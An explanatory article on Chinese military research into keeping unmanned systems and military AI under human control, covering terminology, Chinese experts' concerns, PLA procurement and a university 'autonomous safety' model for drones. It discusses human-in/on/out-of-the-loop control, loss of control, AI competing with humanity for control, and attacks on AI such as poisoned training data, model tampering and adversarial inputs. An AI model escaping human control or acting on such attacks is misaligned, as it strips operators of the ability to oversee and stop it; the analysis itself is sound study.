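# Chinese defense research on trustworthy and controllable autonomy for unmanned systems

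## What counts as Chinese defense research on controllable autonomy

In Chinese defense research on controllable autonomy, engineers, officers and scholars tied to China's armed forces study how to keep unmanned systems and military AI within limits that people set. An unmanned system is a crewless air, land or sea vehicle, together with its ground station and data links. Autonomy is a system's ability to sense, decide and act on a task without a person directing each step. The field includes flight software that keeps a faulty drone from crashing, trials of swarms (groups of unmanned vehicles that act as one coordinated force) and reliability standards. It also includes the debate over how far a commander should trust decision-support AI, which is software that sorts information or proposes plans.

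The customer for this research is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. PLA theorists have long expected "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), in which AI is central to sensing, deciding and striking. The PLA's official dictionary already had an entry for "AI weapon" in 2011, and a 2019 government white paper placed intelligentized warfare "on the horizon" (Kania, *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, 2020). In March 2026 a PLA spokesman for the first time named intelligentization as a priority for defense spending. Zhang Junshe, a military expert, told Guo (*国防支出首提"智能化"*, 2026) that the PLA had largely mechanized and made good progress on information networks, but had only just begun intelligentization.

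At a Politburo study session on military modernization on 30 July 2026, Xi called for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and for gradually building an intelligent military system, according to *Xi Focus* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. He also called for rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation, and for the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces. Nothing in the account concerns machines escaping control. Xi had named that danger six months earlier in a speech about industries of the future rather than weapons. That speech, Xi (2026), *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, lists "technology out of control" (技术失控) as a new risk, along with ethical breaches and data abuse.

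### Who writes it

Four kinds of author produce the research, including PLA universities and academies, and defense-industry companies. The universities and academies are part of the armed forces. The National University of Defense Technology reports to the Central Military Commission, and the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University do much of the PLA's thinking about future war. The companies, most of them large state-owned groups, build the equipment. For example, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China makes the Wing Loong drone, and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation makes the CH-4.

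Civilian-run universities with defense ties are harder to classify. The best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defense," which include Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University. Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, describes them as neither civilian universities nor purely military academies. They answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which funds them and helps choose their presidents and Party secretaries. After 1949, China copied the Soviet model, in which each ministry ran its own colleges. A 1999 reform ended this arrangement for most schools but not for these seven. They also receive support from the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which oversees the defense industry. Beijing Institute of Technology's *国防科工局科研项目* (2022) charts this process at one of the seven. The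 university's research office gathers proposals from its schools, SASTIND has them reviewed and makes the selection, and each project must later pass a test against its agreed indicators.

Professional societies are associations of engineers and scientists that run journals and conferences and write voluntary standards. Their members can come from any of these institutions, and it is normal in the field for people from different institutions to work together. For example, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, a civilian school, drew up a glossary of military AI terms with two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

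### One drone, with more or less human control

Suppose a PLA unit sends a drone along a stretch of coast to find a radar truck and destroy it. With a human in the loop, the drone finds a truck, sends back a picture, and fires only if an officer approves the strike. With a human on the loop, the drone selects and attacks the truck by itself while an officer watches and can call it off. The officer can stop the attack only if the data link works and there is enough time to react. With the human out of the loop, no one takes part after launch.

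All of this can happen on one airframe with different software, so Kania warns that outsiders cannot judge a weapon's autonomy by its appearance. "Meaningful human control," a phrase common in the international debate, comes closest to the human in the loop. The working group behind CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) takes the phrase to mean that a person confirms the critical points, such as verifying the target and launching the strike, and adds that the phrase is not an official military term.

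CISS also distinguishes automatic from autonomous control. A machine under automatic control follows a predetermined pattern, as when the drone holds its altitude, while one under autonomous control makes its own decisions in an unstructured environment, as when the drone picks a new route around a previously unknown air-defense battery. Engineers can check altitude-holding against the pattern, but they cannot list in advance every route the drone might choose, and this causes much of the difficulty in the field.

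Verification means showing by proof, analysis or test that a system meets a stated requirement. For example, a drone may be required to turn for home within ten seconds of losing its data link. An engineer can model the flight software as a set of states and prove that a lost link leads to the turn from every state, or can simulate the case many thousands of times. Test and evaluation means organized trials, before and after a system enters service. In this example, a crew flies the real drone in wind and under jamming, and records how often it turns and how long it takes. Trials can reveal failures that a sound proof leaves out, such as when the jammer that cut the link also disrupted the drone's navigation, so it can no longer find its way home.

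### Three words that mislead in translation

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning no accidents, and security, meaning no successful attacks. English speakers would call it a safety failure if a gust threw a radar-hunting drone into the sea, and a security failure if an enemy took over its data link. Translators have to choose between the two words and are not always consistent. In the English edition of *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a heading reads "Endogenous safety" while the text beneath it discusses "endogenous security." The paper itself covers both subjects. It examines whether a group of unmanned systems is stable and reliable, whether it leaks secrets, whether the right people keep control and whether the group can finish its task after a failure. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI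 Safety vs. AI Security*, complain that English-language authors also swap the two terms. If a passage involves no adversary, its subject is probably safety.

"Controllable" (可控) has two different uses, and Xi used both in an April 2025 speech on AI, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published in Chinese and English as *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*. Speaking of high-end chips and basic software, Xi asked for a system that is 自主可控, which the translation renders as "autonomous, controllable." The phrase means technology that China can make and maintain without foreign suppliers, though the English sounds like a machine that acts by itself under human supervision. The confusion arises because 自主 means "self-reliant" when it describes an industry and "autonomous" when it describes a weapon. Later in the speech, Xi asked for laws, monitoring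 and emergency response to keep AI 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable), using 可控 to mean control by people.

That second phrase also appears in diplomacy. CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), the Chinese original of the glossary, quotes it from China's 2022 paper to the United Nations on autonomous weapons, and the English edition translates it as "secure, reliable, manageable." English readers have therefore seen the same Chinese phrase translated in two ways that differ in meaning. CISS's own definition of controllability is the clearest statement of the human sense. It equates the word with "human control" and requires that people be able to direct, supervise and evaluate an AI system, to intervene, and to suspend or terminate its operation, with a human bearing final responsibility.

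The noun that "controllable" describes usually shows which meaning applies. The word means that China owns the thing when it describes chips, software or supply chains, and that people can stop it when it describes behavior, decisions or weapons. There are exceptions. Shi and colleagues use the supply-chain sense when they call for "independent and controllable technology," but when they ask whether the direction in which a swarm's learning algorithm evolves is "autonomous and controllable," they are clearly worried about behavior.

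失控 ("loss of control") is the most important term for judging what Chinese researchers fear. Li Qiang, who directs the military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry on it in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, dated 28 December 2025. Li found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in the Chinese literature, so he started from the concept of control and defined its absence. The term can mean that a system stops following its set rules or people's will, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage the system.

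A drone whose faulty targeting software sends it after a fishing boat has broken its rules, even if the operator has a perfect link and calls it back at once. A drone that flies its programmed route without error after its operators have lost the link has broken no rule, but nobody can recall it. Li's proposed definition covers both cases: either an AI system fails to operate in line with the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. He suggests borrowing two tests from international law to decide how much control is enough. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it organizes, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as paying for or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. For a drone, the difference is roughly between planning the mission and ordering the strike.

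This definition is broad, and the entry extends it further. It cites a national governance framework on the possibility that AI becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. It also applies 失控 to terrorists' use of AI to learn how to make nuclear or biological weapons, which English-language writers would call misuse. A Chinese article that warns of 失控 may therefore refer to a software fault, a severed link, criminal use or a rebellious machine, so the word alone is poor evidence of fear of machine rebellion.

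### How to recognize defense research when the funding is hidden

The main defense funding sources are SASTIND's national defense basic research program (国防基础科研计划), the 173 program of the Central Military Commission (CMC)'s science and technology commission, and the equipment pre-research funds (装备预研) of the CMC's Equipment Development Department. Some of the calls are public. The first theme in SASTIND's *国防科技工业强基工程基础研究与前沿技术项目指南* (2018) is intelligent detection, recognition and autonomous control. The English translation from Georgetown University's CSET, *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry at the Grassroots*, gives the state's share of the larger projects as 3 to 5 million yuan. *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）* lists open pre-research projects and the military purpose of each. One entry offers up to 2 million yuan for a helmet display that soldiers in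 urban special operations can control with their eyes, with no more than 5 percent false triggers.

A paper that acknowledges one of these funds counts as defense research, but a paper that doesn't may still count. Openly published papers often list only a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which pays for basic research of every kind, and some list no funding. Readers then have to judge a paper by its affiliations, co-authors, journal and stated use of the method.

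A laboratory's English name may not show that it does defense work. For *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) began with more than 200 laboratories that they knew or suspected did such work, collected every Chinese and English variant of their names, and searched for articles co-written with American institutions from January 2019 to July 2025. They then looked for Chinese sources confirming that each laboratory had an official defense designation. Only two of the 45 that remained had "defense" in any English version of their names. Stoff and colleagues, who favor tighter limits on such collaboration, infer from this well-documented pattern that the omission is deliberate. Readers can check the Chinese name for 国防 ("national defense") and, if that is missing too, find out who supervises the laboratory, since SASTIND runs some state key laboratories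 whose titles omit the term.

A defense affiliation does not make every paper defense research. A Beihang paper on crop-spraying, for example, would not count. Murphy argues that even at the Seven Sons, the project, the people and the field all need to be considered. It would also be a mistake to rule out papers from civilian universities. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker*, which rates 186 institutions, lists Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, with top-secret credentials, but it also lists Peking University, a civilian school, with secret ones. A Peking University paper on assigning targets to a swarm, with a co-author from a missile institute, would very probably count as defense research.

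The article by Shi and colleagues counts as defense research because of its stated use, though its subject is wider than weapons. One heading presents the security of cooperating unmanned systems as a way to enhance China's military power, and Shi and colleagues urge the country to seize the "strategic commanding height" in the technology. Other parts of the text deal with unemployment and with civilian uses such as parcel sorting and unmanned supermarkets. The funding and the journal don't settle the classification, because the funding field on the journal's English page is blank and the journal belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises on both civilian and military matters.

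### What open sources cannot show

Most of this research is not public. Nanchang Hangkong University's *各类科技项目信息指南* (2022), a guide for the university's own researchers, describes a call under the 173 program with 19 research directions in its public class, 295 in class A and 89 in class B. The Equipment Development Department's review rules, *"十三五"装备预研共用技术和领域基金项目立项评审工作规范* (2017), forbid reviewers to disclose classified content in any form. Even the work that is published in journals may have been done several years earlier, according to Stoff and colleagues.

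The public evidence has its worst gaps on the questions that matter most for control. A published method doesn't establish that the PLA uses it, and a drone that behaves well in a company's video may have had a pilot throughout. Kania adds that disclosures about new weapons can serve as signals to rivals or as disinformation. In 2020 she found no public PLA policy on how it tests such systems, and no Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon directive that governs autonomy in American weapons. Motives are the hardest to judge from outside. An engineer who opens a paper with the danger of losing control may be worried about it, or may mention it because reviewers like to see it.

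## What Chinese defense experts say could go wrong

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read 130 Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), which gives broader evidence of the field's worries than one engineer's opening paragraph. The articles date from 2020 to 2022, so the study describes those years and may not match the PLA of today.

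In the Lawfare podcast *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), Bresnick said people in the United States kept telling him that China was catching up in military AI and that it cared less about the risks than Americans did. Nobody could give him a convincing source, so he spent about six months reading what Chinese experts had written for one another.

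### How Bresnick chose the articles

Bresnick searched the titles and abstracts in China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a database of millions of Chinese papers. He found about 250 papers and kept the 130 that dealt with military AI. Of these, 59 discuss obstacles to building or using it, and he read those most closely. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defense-industry authors wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 list no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or another government body.

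Bresnick's search terms favored people who think about war between great powers over people who write flight software. He paired "deterrence," "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability" (when no nuclear power sees a reason to strike first) with "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning," and he also paired "weapon" with "artificial intelligence." He did not search for "drone," "swarm" or "control." An essay on AI in a nuclear crisis would almost certainly enter the sample, while a paper on keeping a damaged drone in the air would enter only if its abstract mentioned AI and weapons.

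Open criticism of the PLA can damage a Chinese author's career, so Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness. If an author calls for test standards for drone swarms, he infers that the PLA lacks good ones. This is often reasonable, but engineers everywhere end papers by asking for more research, so the method can overstate the PLA's weaknesses. Censorship biases the sample in the opposite direction, because authors may keep their worst doubts to themselves and the state can remove whole publications.

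Many authors also lack access to classified information, and those who have it are unlikely to publish it. This weakens some claims more than others. An author can know from open research that neural networks are hard to explain, but one who writes that the PLA has no standard for testing a weapon may be unaware of a classified one.

### Six reasons for distrust

Bresnick groups the experts' doubts about AI systems themselves into six categories. The most common is explainability, meaning whether people can find out why a system produced its answer. If the radar-hunting drone reports that it has found its truck, the officer who must approve the strike may ask how it identified the truck. A neural network reaches its answer through a huge number of small calculations, none of which amounts to a reason, so the officer has to trust it blindly or refuse. The experts expect many officers to refuse.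 A few experts warn against using such systems in nuclear command or early warning, where a false alarm could be disastrous.

Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, writing on arms control, say it is hard to predict what autonomous weapons will do next because they depend on neural networks, deep learning and fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with degrees of truth instead of yes or no. Other authors expect unpredictable systems to cause more accidents.

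Several authors doubt that current AI is reliable enough for war. They expect it to become less reliable as systems grow more complex, partly because there will be more chances for setup errors. In an article on American military AI, Sun Haiyong argues that unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely.

Robustness, which Bresnick groups with security, means that a system keeps working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. An enemy can create an adversarial sample, an input that makes a model err, such as a paint pattern that makes a radar truck look like a bus. Enemies can also corrupt the training data, tamper with the algorithm or seize control of the system. Two PLA-affiliated authors cite a 2011 cyberattack on American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as proof that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable. A force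 often can't tell whether an intruder is inside its network, so it may doubt systems that are working properly.

Bias is a consistent error in one direction, and the Chinese experts worry about it mainly in image recognition. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing, who study how AI changes intelligence gathering, warn of misjudgments and false alarms.

Concerns about controllability come closest to the fear that a machine will escape its operators. In an article on crimes involving AI weapons, Du Jin calls for limits on deploying military AI because people may not be able to control it. Du and Zhang Guyue, who writes on the law of war, warn that incomplete control could endanger society.

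In his table of concerns, Bresnick cites only these two legal articles for controllability. He cites 13 papers for explainability, five each for reliability and predictability, two for robustness and one for bias. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the table gives examples. Elsewhere in the study, Bresnick spends several pages on robustness and cites a third paper on losing control. Even so, machines escaping control looks like a minor theme in this sample, and most of the distrust concerns software that people can't understand or depend on.

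Some of the distrust may also be secondhand. The paper Bresnick cites most often in the table, by Zeng Zilin, is about the American military's efforts to adopt AI and its difficulties in doing so. A Chinese author who reports that the Pentagon struggles with explainability may share the worry or may only be describing a rival's problems.

### Why jamming is an argument for autonomy

Operators supervise most drones by radio, and an enemy will try to jam the signal. Chinese defense experts say that the PLA's older data links are fragile, that satellite links can be slow and that drone video strains the available bandwidth. Long-range links under water may be impossible. Swarms are harder to connect than single drones because each member has to keep exchanging data with the others.

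If the radar-hunting drone needs permission to fire, an enemy can disarm it by jamming its communications link. Jamming is much less effective if the drone can finish the mission alone, so some of the Chinese experts Bresnick cites call for more autonomy. CSET researchers who studied the PLA's 2020 contracts likewise thought the PLA might make up for weak networks by equipping its vehicles with onboard AI that lets them operate partly or entirely without people.

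But once the link fails, the drone has to rely on the same software that these experts call fragile and unpredictable, and no officer can step in if it mistakes a bus for a truck.

One solution is to protect the link between the drone and its operator. Chinese defense experts suggest 5G, radios that avoid interference, and networks that reorganize themselves when the enemy shoots down some of the drones in them. These measures keep a person involved for longer, though none can guarantee a connection in a major war. The alternative is to make the drone trustworthy enough to work alone, but the experts find that the PLA does not have enough data, standards or tests to do this.

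### Too little data, too few standards and weak tests

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so the PLA has little combat data for training AI. Exercises are smaller and less intense than battle, and simulations take time and money. A model trained on data from exercises and simulations may work well on the range but fail in war. Combat data would not fully solve the problem either, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what the sensors recorded. Zhang Guyue doubts that a weapon can ever gain combat experience from data.

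The PLA also wastes some of the data it has. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy report that some military data exists only on paper, which introduces errors and prevents other units from using it. To cope with the data shortage, several experts suggest using methods that learn from few examples or building human knowledge into the system. Others suggest hiring commercial firms to process the data.

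China has since been able to study the drone war between Russia and Ukraine. In *Learning Without Bleeding*, Lee and Bondar (2026) trace how quickly Chinese analysts pick up battlefield innovations from that war and how the PLA turns them into training and equipment. These lessons can't replace the recordings needed to train AI. CSET researchers wrote in *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the PLA still lacked many of these recordings. As examples of what military AI needs, they gave classified images of military platforms and the electronic signatures of radars.

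Standards for data and connections matter because different companies build the parts of a combat system. Without them, one company's drone may be unable to use another's target report, and engineers may struggle to replace a faulty component. Guo Yongjin and Ju Hongbin complain that unmanned maritime equipment is developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions." Other authors ask for standards on algorithms, training data and the testing of intelligent weapons.

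More money cannot entirely solve the problem of testing. Niu and Wang argue that no evaluation is complete because nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation that war might produce. They add that the tests themselves can be dangerous. Xue Ying and Fang Chao point out that engineers have trouble measuring how intelligent a system is, which gives users less reason to trust it. Testing a drone individually is also not enough if it will fly in a swarm, because the swarm can fail in ways that individual drones do not.

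Bresnick found more proposals for new test methods than descriptions of existing failures. Chinese authors suggest standard datasets for AI missiles, better simulations and special test sites for unmanned equipment. His evidence that Chinese testing is weak therefore depends heavily on interpreting these suggestions as admissions that current testing is inadequate.

### What the authors want to prevent

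The authors give four main reasons for caring about these weaknesses:

- **Escalation.** An AI system raises a false alarm or fires when nobody meant it to, the other side takes this for a deliberate act, and a crisis turns into a war.
- **Civilian deaths.** Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting argue that AI can't make value judgments or tell fighters from civilians. Another group of authors notes how hard it is to separate warships from civilian ships in crowded waters.
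- **Hitting friendly forces.** A weapon that misidentifies targets can attack its own side. The authors of *China's AI Arsenal* list this among the practical problems of drone warfare that the fighting in Ukraine has exposed.
- **Weapons that fail or sit unused.** Untrustworthy AI may lose battles, and soldiers who don't trust a system will use it badly or leave it switched off.

An officer can hold the last view without fearing AI, and in that case more trustworthy software is a way to field more AI. Most of the experts want China to build these weapons. They often call AI a "double-edged sword," but they also see it as the PLA's best chance of overtaking the American military. Bresnick singles out only one expert who explicitly urges caution in using it.

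Escalation is the most common fear in related work. Ryan Fedasiuk reviewed 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 for CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020). Those that discussed strategic stability most often argued that AI could increase miscalculation or escalation and make it harder to retaliate after an attack. For *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), published by Lawfare, Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles, most by people who worked for the PLA or the defense industry. Almost all the articles that discussed AI and escalation argued that AI would make escalation harder to control.

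Chinese defense experts describe several things that could go wrong. AI could speed up operations until leaders have no time to think, and commanders could hand decisions to machines that don't hold back when they should. A system that nobody fully understands could behave unexpectedly inside a nuclear command network. Countries racing one another could field weapons before testing them properly, and cyberattacks could set off a wider conflict.

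Much of this literature is about losing control of a crisis, which can happen even if every machine works as instructed. Authors from the PLA Air Force, for example, write that AI will "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Two systems working as instructed could respond to each other within seconds and start a war before either government has met. Some authors also fear that an autonomous weapon will itself get out of control, but they treat this as one of several causes of escalation.

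The Chinese defense experts Fedasiuk studied also worried that American AI would overwhelm China's air defenses or leave Beijing less time to respond to an attack. They tended to overestimate what the American military could do. Their warnings about AI and stability could double as arguments for building more Chinese AI.

The reviews show how common the fear is among people who already write about strategy, but not how many drone engineers worry about a nuclear crisis. Bresnick used "strategic stability" as a search term for his longer study, and Fedasiuk set out to assess arguments on that subject. In the Lawfare article, "almost every paper" refers only to papers that discussed escalation.

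Some evidence suggests that the worry is sincere. According to PLA guidance from 2013, measured escalation can help achieve political goals, and Chinese strategists have generally been confident that Beijing can manage a conventional crisis and gain from it. Bresnick argues that the articles contradict this view, and an author who only wanted to please the authorities would probably not have contradicted it. Some of the fear may still come from abroad. A reviewer of Bresnick's longer study remarked that Chinese analysts rarely discuss cyberattacks leading to armed conflict, and that one author who did may have been repeating an American argument.

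### What the PLA has tried to buy since

CSET's newer studies use purchasing records from 2023 and 2024, which show what the PLA wanted to buy and whom it chose to pay. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts won by 1,560 organizations. Large state-owned groups won the most contracts each, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations with at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. The notices that give a price average about $256,000, so these were mostly small projects. Many of the suppliers were also newcomers, so the lack of standards that the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study complained about matters more.

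*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public PLA requests for proposals. Several match the worries Chinese defense experts raised from 2020 to 2022. The PLA sought algorithms to resist jamming and ways for mixed swarms to exchange data. One request sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. According to *China's AI Arsenal*, the PLA is also building prototypes of AI that can pilot unmanned combat vehicles. The PLA appears to be pursuing better communication links and more autonomy at the same time.

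The PLA also wants decision-support AI for targeting and planning. Probasco and colleagues suggest that one motive is the PLA's lack of trust in its own officers' judgment. The Chinese experts whose articles Bresnick reviewed feared that people would rely too much on AI, and an inexperienced officer is less likely to notice when the software is wrong. *China's AI Arsenal* warns that the PLA could misread military and diplomatic signals if it relies too heavily on AI advice.

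Many of the requests gave suppliers only three to six months, which is enough time to build a prototype but hardly enough to test it in the range of conditions the earlier articles discussed. The PLA may be using cheap prototypes to learn what fails before it commits to anything larger, so the short deadlines don't prove that it skips testing. The requests also don't show which systems worked or entered service. Outsiders can't check the requests because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld the references. Probasco and colleagues also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies, so their report has little on how the PLA specifies vehicle control.

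## A drone that protects itself: the "autonomous safety" model from Northwestern Polytechnical University

In *无人机系统自主安全*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2023) from Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, offer one answer to how a drone should behave once an enemy has cut its data link. Outsiders can learn little about this from the PLA's purchasing records. The researchers want a drone to detect and defeat threats to itself with as little outside help as possible, an ability they call "autonomous safety" (自主安全). Their English title translates *anquan* as "safety and security," which fits the idea better than "safety" alone.

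### A complaint about autonomy scales

Pan and colleagues begin with the scales engineers use to rank autonomy. They argue that research on these scales put autonomy first and assumed the vehicle was already safe. Their main example is ALFUS (autonomy levels for unmanned systems), which American government laboratories, military users and contractors began in 2003 under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) set out version 1.0 in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*.

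ALFUS scores a vehicle on the complexity of its missions, the difficulty of its surroundings and its independence from people. The autonomy level is the independence score alone, and the other two scores give it context. Huang and colleagues point out that without that context, a washing machine would rank as highly autonomous because nobody needs to touch it during a cycle.

| Autonomy level | Share of time people spend interacting with the vehicle | What people do |
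|---|---|---|
| 0 | No figure | Control it remotely |
| 1–3 | 66–95% | Make decisions and set waypoints |
| 4–6 | 36–65% | Approve decisions and set tactical goals |
| 7–9 | 6–35% | Set strategic goals and receive reports |
| 10 | Near zero | Negotiate with the vehicle when it contacts them |

The complaint has some merit, because the independence score doesn't measure whether the vehicle can avoid a collision or resist hijacking. A drone could reach level 9 and still crash because it followed a false satellite signal.

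But the ALFUS group did consider safety. Huang and colleagues propose that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability the vehicle has. Their draft measures of environmental difficulty include the vehicle's ability to withstand jamming and lost communications. They also sketch how a series of safety measures, from sound equipment design to evacuating a community, could apply to unmanned systems. A conference paper on ALFUS (Huang, 2007) is subtitled "Safety and Application Issues." The group left most of this work unfinished and never gave safety its own score.

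Under the American approach, risk depends on the gap between requirement and capability, so a simple drone on an easy mission can be safe with an operator in charge. Pan and colleagues instead want safety to come from the drone itself, and they rank drones by how far each one achieves this.

### The definition and its three kinds of threat

Pan and colleagues define autonomous safety as a highly autonomous drone's ability to carry out its mission and keep itself safe. The drone should do as much as possible by itself, use as few onboard resources as possible, and rely little or not at all on people or outside equipment. It should also avoid unsafe conditions, survive accidents and deliberate attacks, and pose no threat to people or the environment.

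The paper sorts the dangers into three domains:

- **Physical threats** include fixed and moving obstacles, and electromagnetic interference.
- **Informational threats** include eavesdropping, malicious software, flaws in chips, false satellite signals and hijacking of the radio link.
- **Threats to the AI itself** include corrupted training data, tampering with the model and inputs that an enemy has designed to make it err. Pan and colleagues also put the AI's own weaknesses here, such as opaque reasoning and trouble understanding a changing scene.

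The list of physical threats oddly includes the geofence, a virtual boundary that people set to keep drones out of an area. Pan and colleagues probably mean that a drone should avoid the boundary as it would a wall, but they don't explain why they count a limit set by people as a threat.

Their review of earlier research gives reasons for treating the domains together. Existing drone safety work centers on collision avoidance. Some methods rely on other aircraft broadcasting their positions and fail when an aircraft doesn't broadcast, so a drone also needs its own radar or cameras. The AI relies on data from those sensors, which gives an attacker another way to deceive it. Combining several sensors makes deception harder but doesn't stop every attack. Encryption protects the data link, but small drones have little computing power or energy to spare for it.

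A defense in one domain can also leave another exposed. Pan and colleagues give the example of a drone that escapes electronic jamming while an enemy steals its core data, which they consider just as unacceptable. They conclude that adding protections one by one will not be enough when several threats occur at once.

### The R3 model

Pan and colleagues organize the drone's defenses by combining two established cycles. IPDRR, a cybersecurity framework from NIST, consists of identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding and recovering. John Boyd, an American Air Force officer, developed the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop in the 1970s to describe decisions in combat.

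IPDRR often deals with stationary or even offline systems, while a drone has to respond as it flies. OODA repeats constantly and can improve through feedback, but Pan and colleagues call it passive because nothing happens until the system observes something. Their R3 model merges the two into representation, reasoning and response.

| R3 step | From IPDRR | From OODA |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Identify, protect | Observe |
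| Reasoning | Detect | Orient |
| Response | Respond, recover | Decide, act |

Suppose an enemy feeds the radar-hunting drone a false satellite position. In the representation step, the drone combines its satellite fix, camera images, motion data and network alerts into a common picture. Combining them is difficult because the data arrive at different times and in different forms. Pan and colleagues call this the first problem that research on autonomous safety has to solve.

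In the reasoning step, the drone works out what the picture means and what may happen next. The satellite fix has moved two kilometers while the motion sensors show a steady course, so deception is more likely than a gust. The drone also plans for how the attack might develop. Pan and colleagues want it to choose among its predictions by minimizing "expected free energy," but they don't work through the calculation. This quantity, from theoretical neuroscience, combines the risk of unwanted outcomes with uncertainty.

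In the response step, the drone can reject the false signal at once, but it then has to correct its course repeatedly as it moves. It must also check that the correction creates no new danger, such as a path into a ridge.

This sequence divides the work sensibly, but it is only an outline. Pan and colleagues don't specify which algorithm should recognize an attack, how certain a detection must be before the drone acts, or how quickly the drone must respond. The methods that keep a damaged or disturbed aircraft flying belong to flight control, where other Chinese researchers have published much more precise work.

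### How PASS measures the ability

PASS, short for "power of autonomous safety and security," is meant to quantify this ability. The calculation starts with a list of N cases, each defined by the threats in it and the drone's level of autonomy. A false satellite signal sent to a drone following fixed waypoints is therefore a different case from the same signal sent to a drone that plans its own route.

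The drone's onboard resources fall into three sets:

- **Sensing:** cameras, navigation, communications and environmental sensors.
- **Computing:** algorithms and the hardware that runs them.
- **Execution:** propulsion, attitude control and mission equipment.

Engineers then use past data to link the cases to the resources. They can take these data from flight records or collect them in special experimental flights. The results form the prior matrix Θ, which has a row for each of the N cases and a column for each of the three kinds of resource. Each entry, ϑ, summarizes the data from earlier flights about one kind of resource in one case.

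Next come the resources that this particular drone has available. An allocation plan, ξ, assigns some of them to the threats in each case, and an evaluation function, μ, gives the plan's cost. The posterior matrix Ω has the same shape as Θ, but its entries are the probabilities of different costs for the plan, given the past data. PASS is the lowest total that any permitted plan can reach:

PASS = minimum over ξ of Σ ( ‖E[μ(ξ) | ϑ]‖ + h/ϱ )

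The sum runs over every case and all three kinds of resource. E[μ(ξ) | ϑ] is the plan's expected cost given the past data, and h is a penalty for relying on people or outside resources. A smaller ϱ gives that penalty more weight. A plan may use only equipment the drone has.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a drone receives a false satellite signal and has two possible plans. An operator can watch the video and steer, or the drone can compare its camera images with a stored map. Past flights suggest that the map method has an 80 percent chance of a computing load of 0.5 and a 20 percent chance of a load of 1.0, so the expected load is 0.6.

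| Invented figures | Operator steers | Drone uses the map |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sensing cost | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected computing cost | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected execution cost | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total penalty for outside help, h | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total if ϱ = 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Total if ϱ = 0.25 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

When ϱ is 1, the best plan is to let the operator steer, with a PASS of 1.3, but when ϱ is 0.25, the best plan is for the drone to act alone, with a PASS of 1.8. The attack, the aircraft and the operator's skill are the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of ϱ determines whether a person takes part. Pan and colleagues don't recommend a value.

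### Five grades

Pan and colleagues divide autonomous safety into five grades. Here "outside help" includes both human intervention and external resources, so a warning from a ground radar would count, as would an operator's command.

| Grade | How the drone deals with threats | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A person flies it throughout and handles every threat | 100% |
| A2 | It handles a few threats with preset methods, which a person starts and stops | 80% |
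| A3 | A person identifies the threat and designs the defense. The drone carries it out, and the person takes over if it fails | 50% |
| A4 | It identifies threats and chooses its defense, with limited outside support | 20% |
| A5 | It predicts, assesses and defeats threats by itself | 5% |

An A1 drone may warn its operator of a course error or briefly brake in an emergency, but Pan and colleagues say it has no autonomous safety. They describe an A5 drone as needing no human intervention or outside resources, which doesn't quite agree with the 5 percent figure beside that description.

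The percentages are the same as the first five in a NASA scale for high-altitude, long-endurance drones, which the paper reprints. They don't come from tests of autonomous safety. NASA uses them to describe human involvement in flying the aircraft. Pan and colleagues apply them to human and external help against threats, but give no evidence that the two should match.

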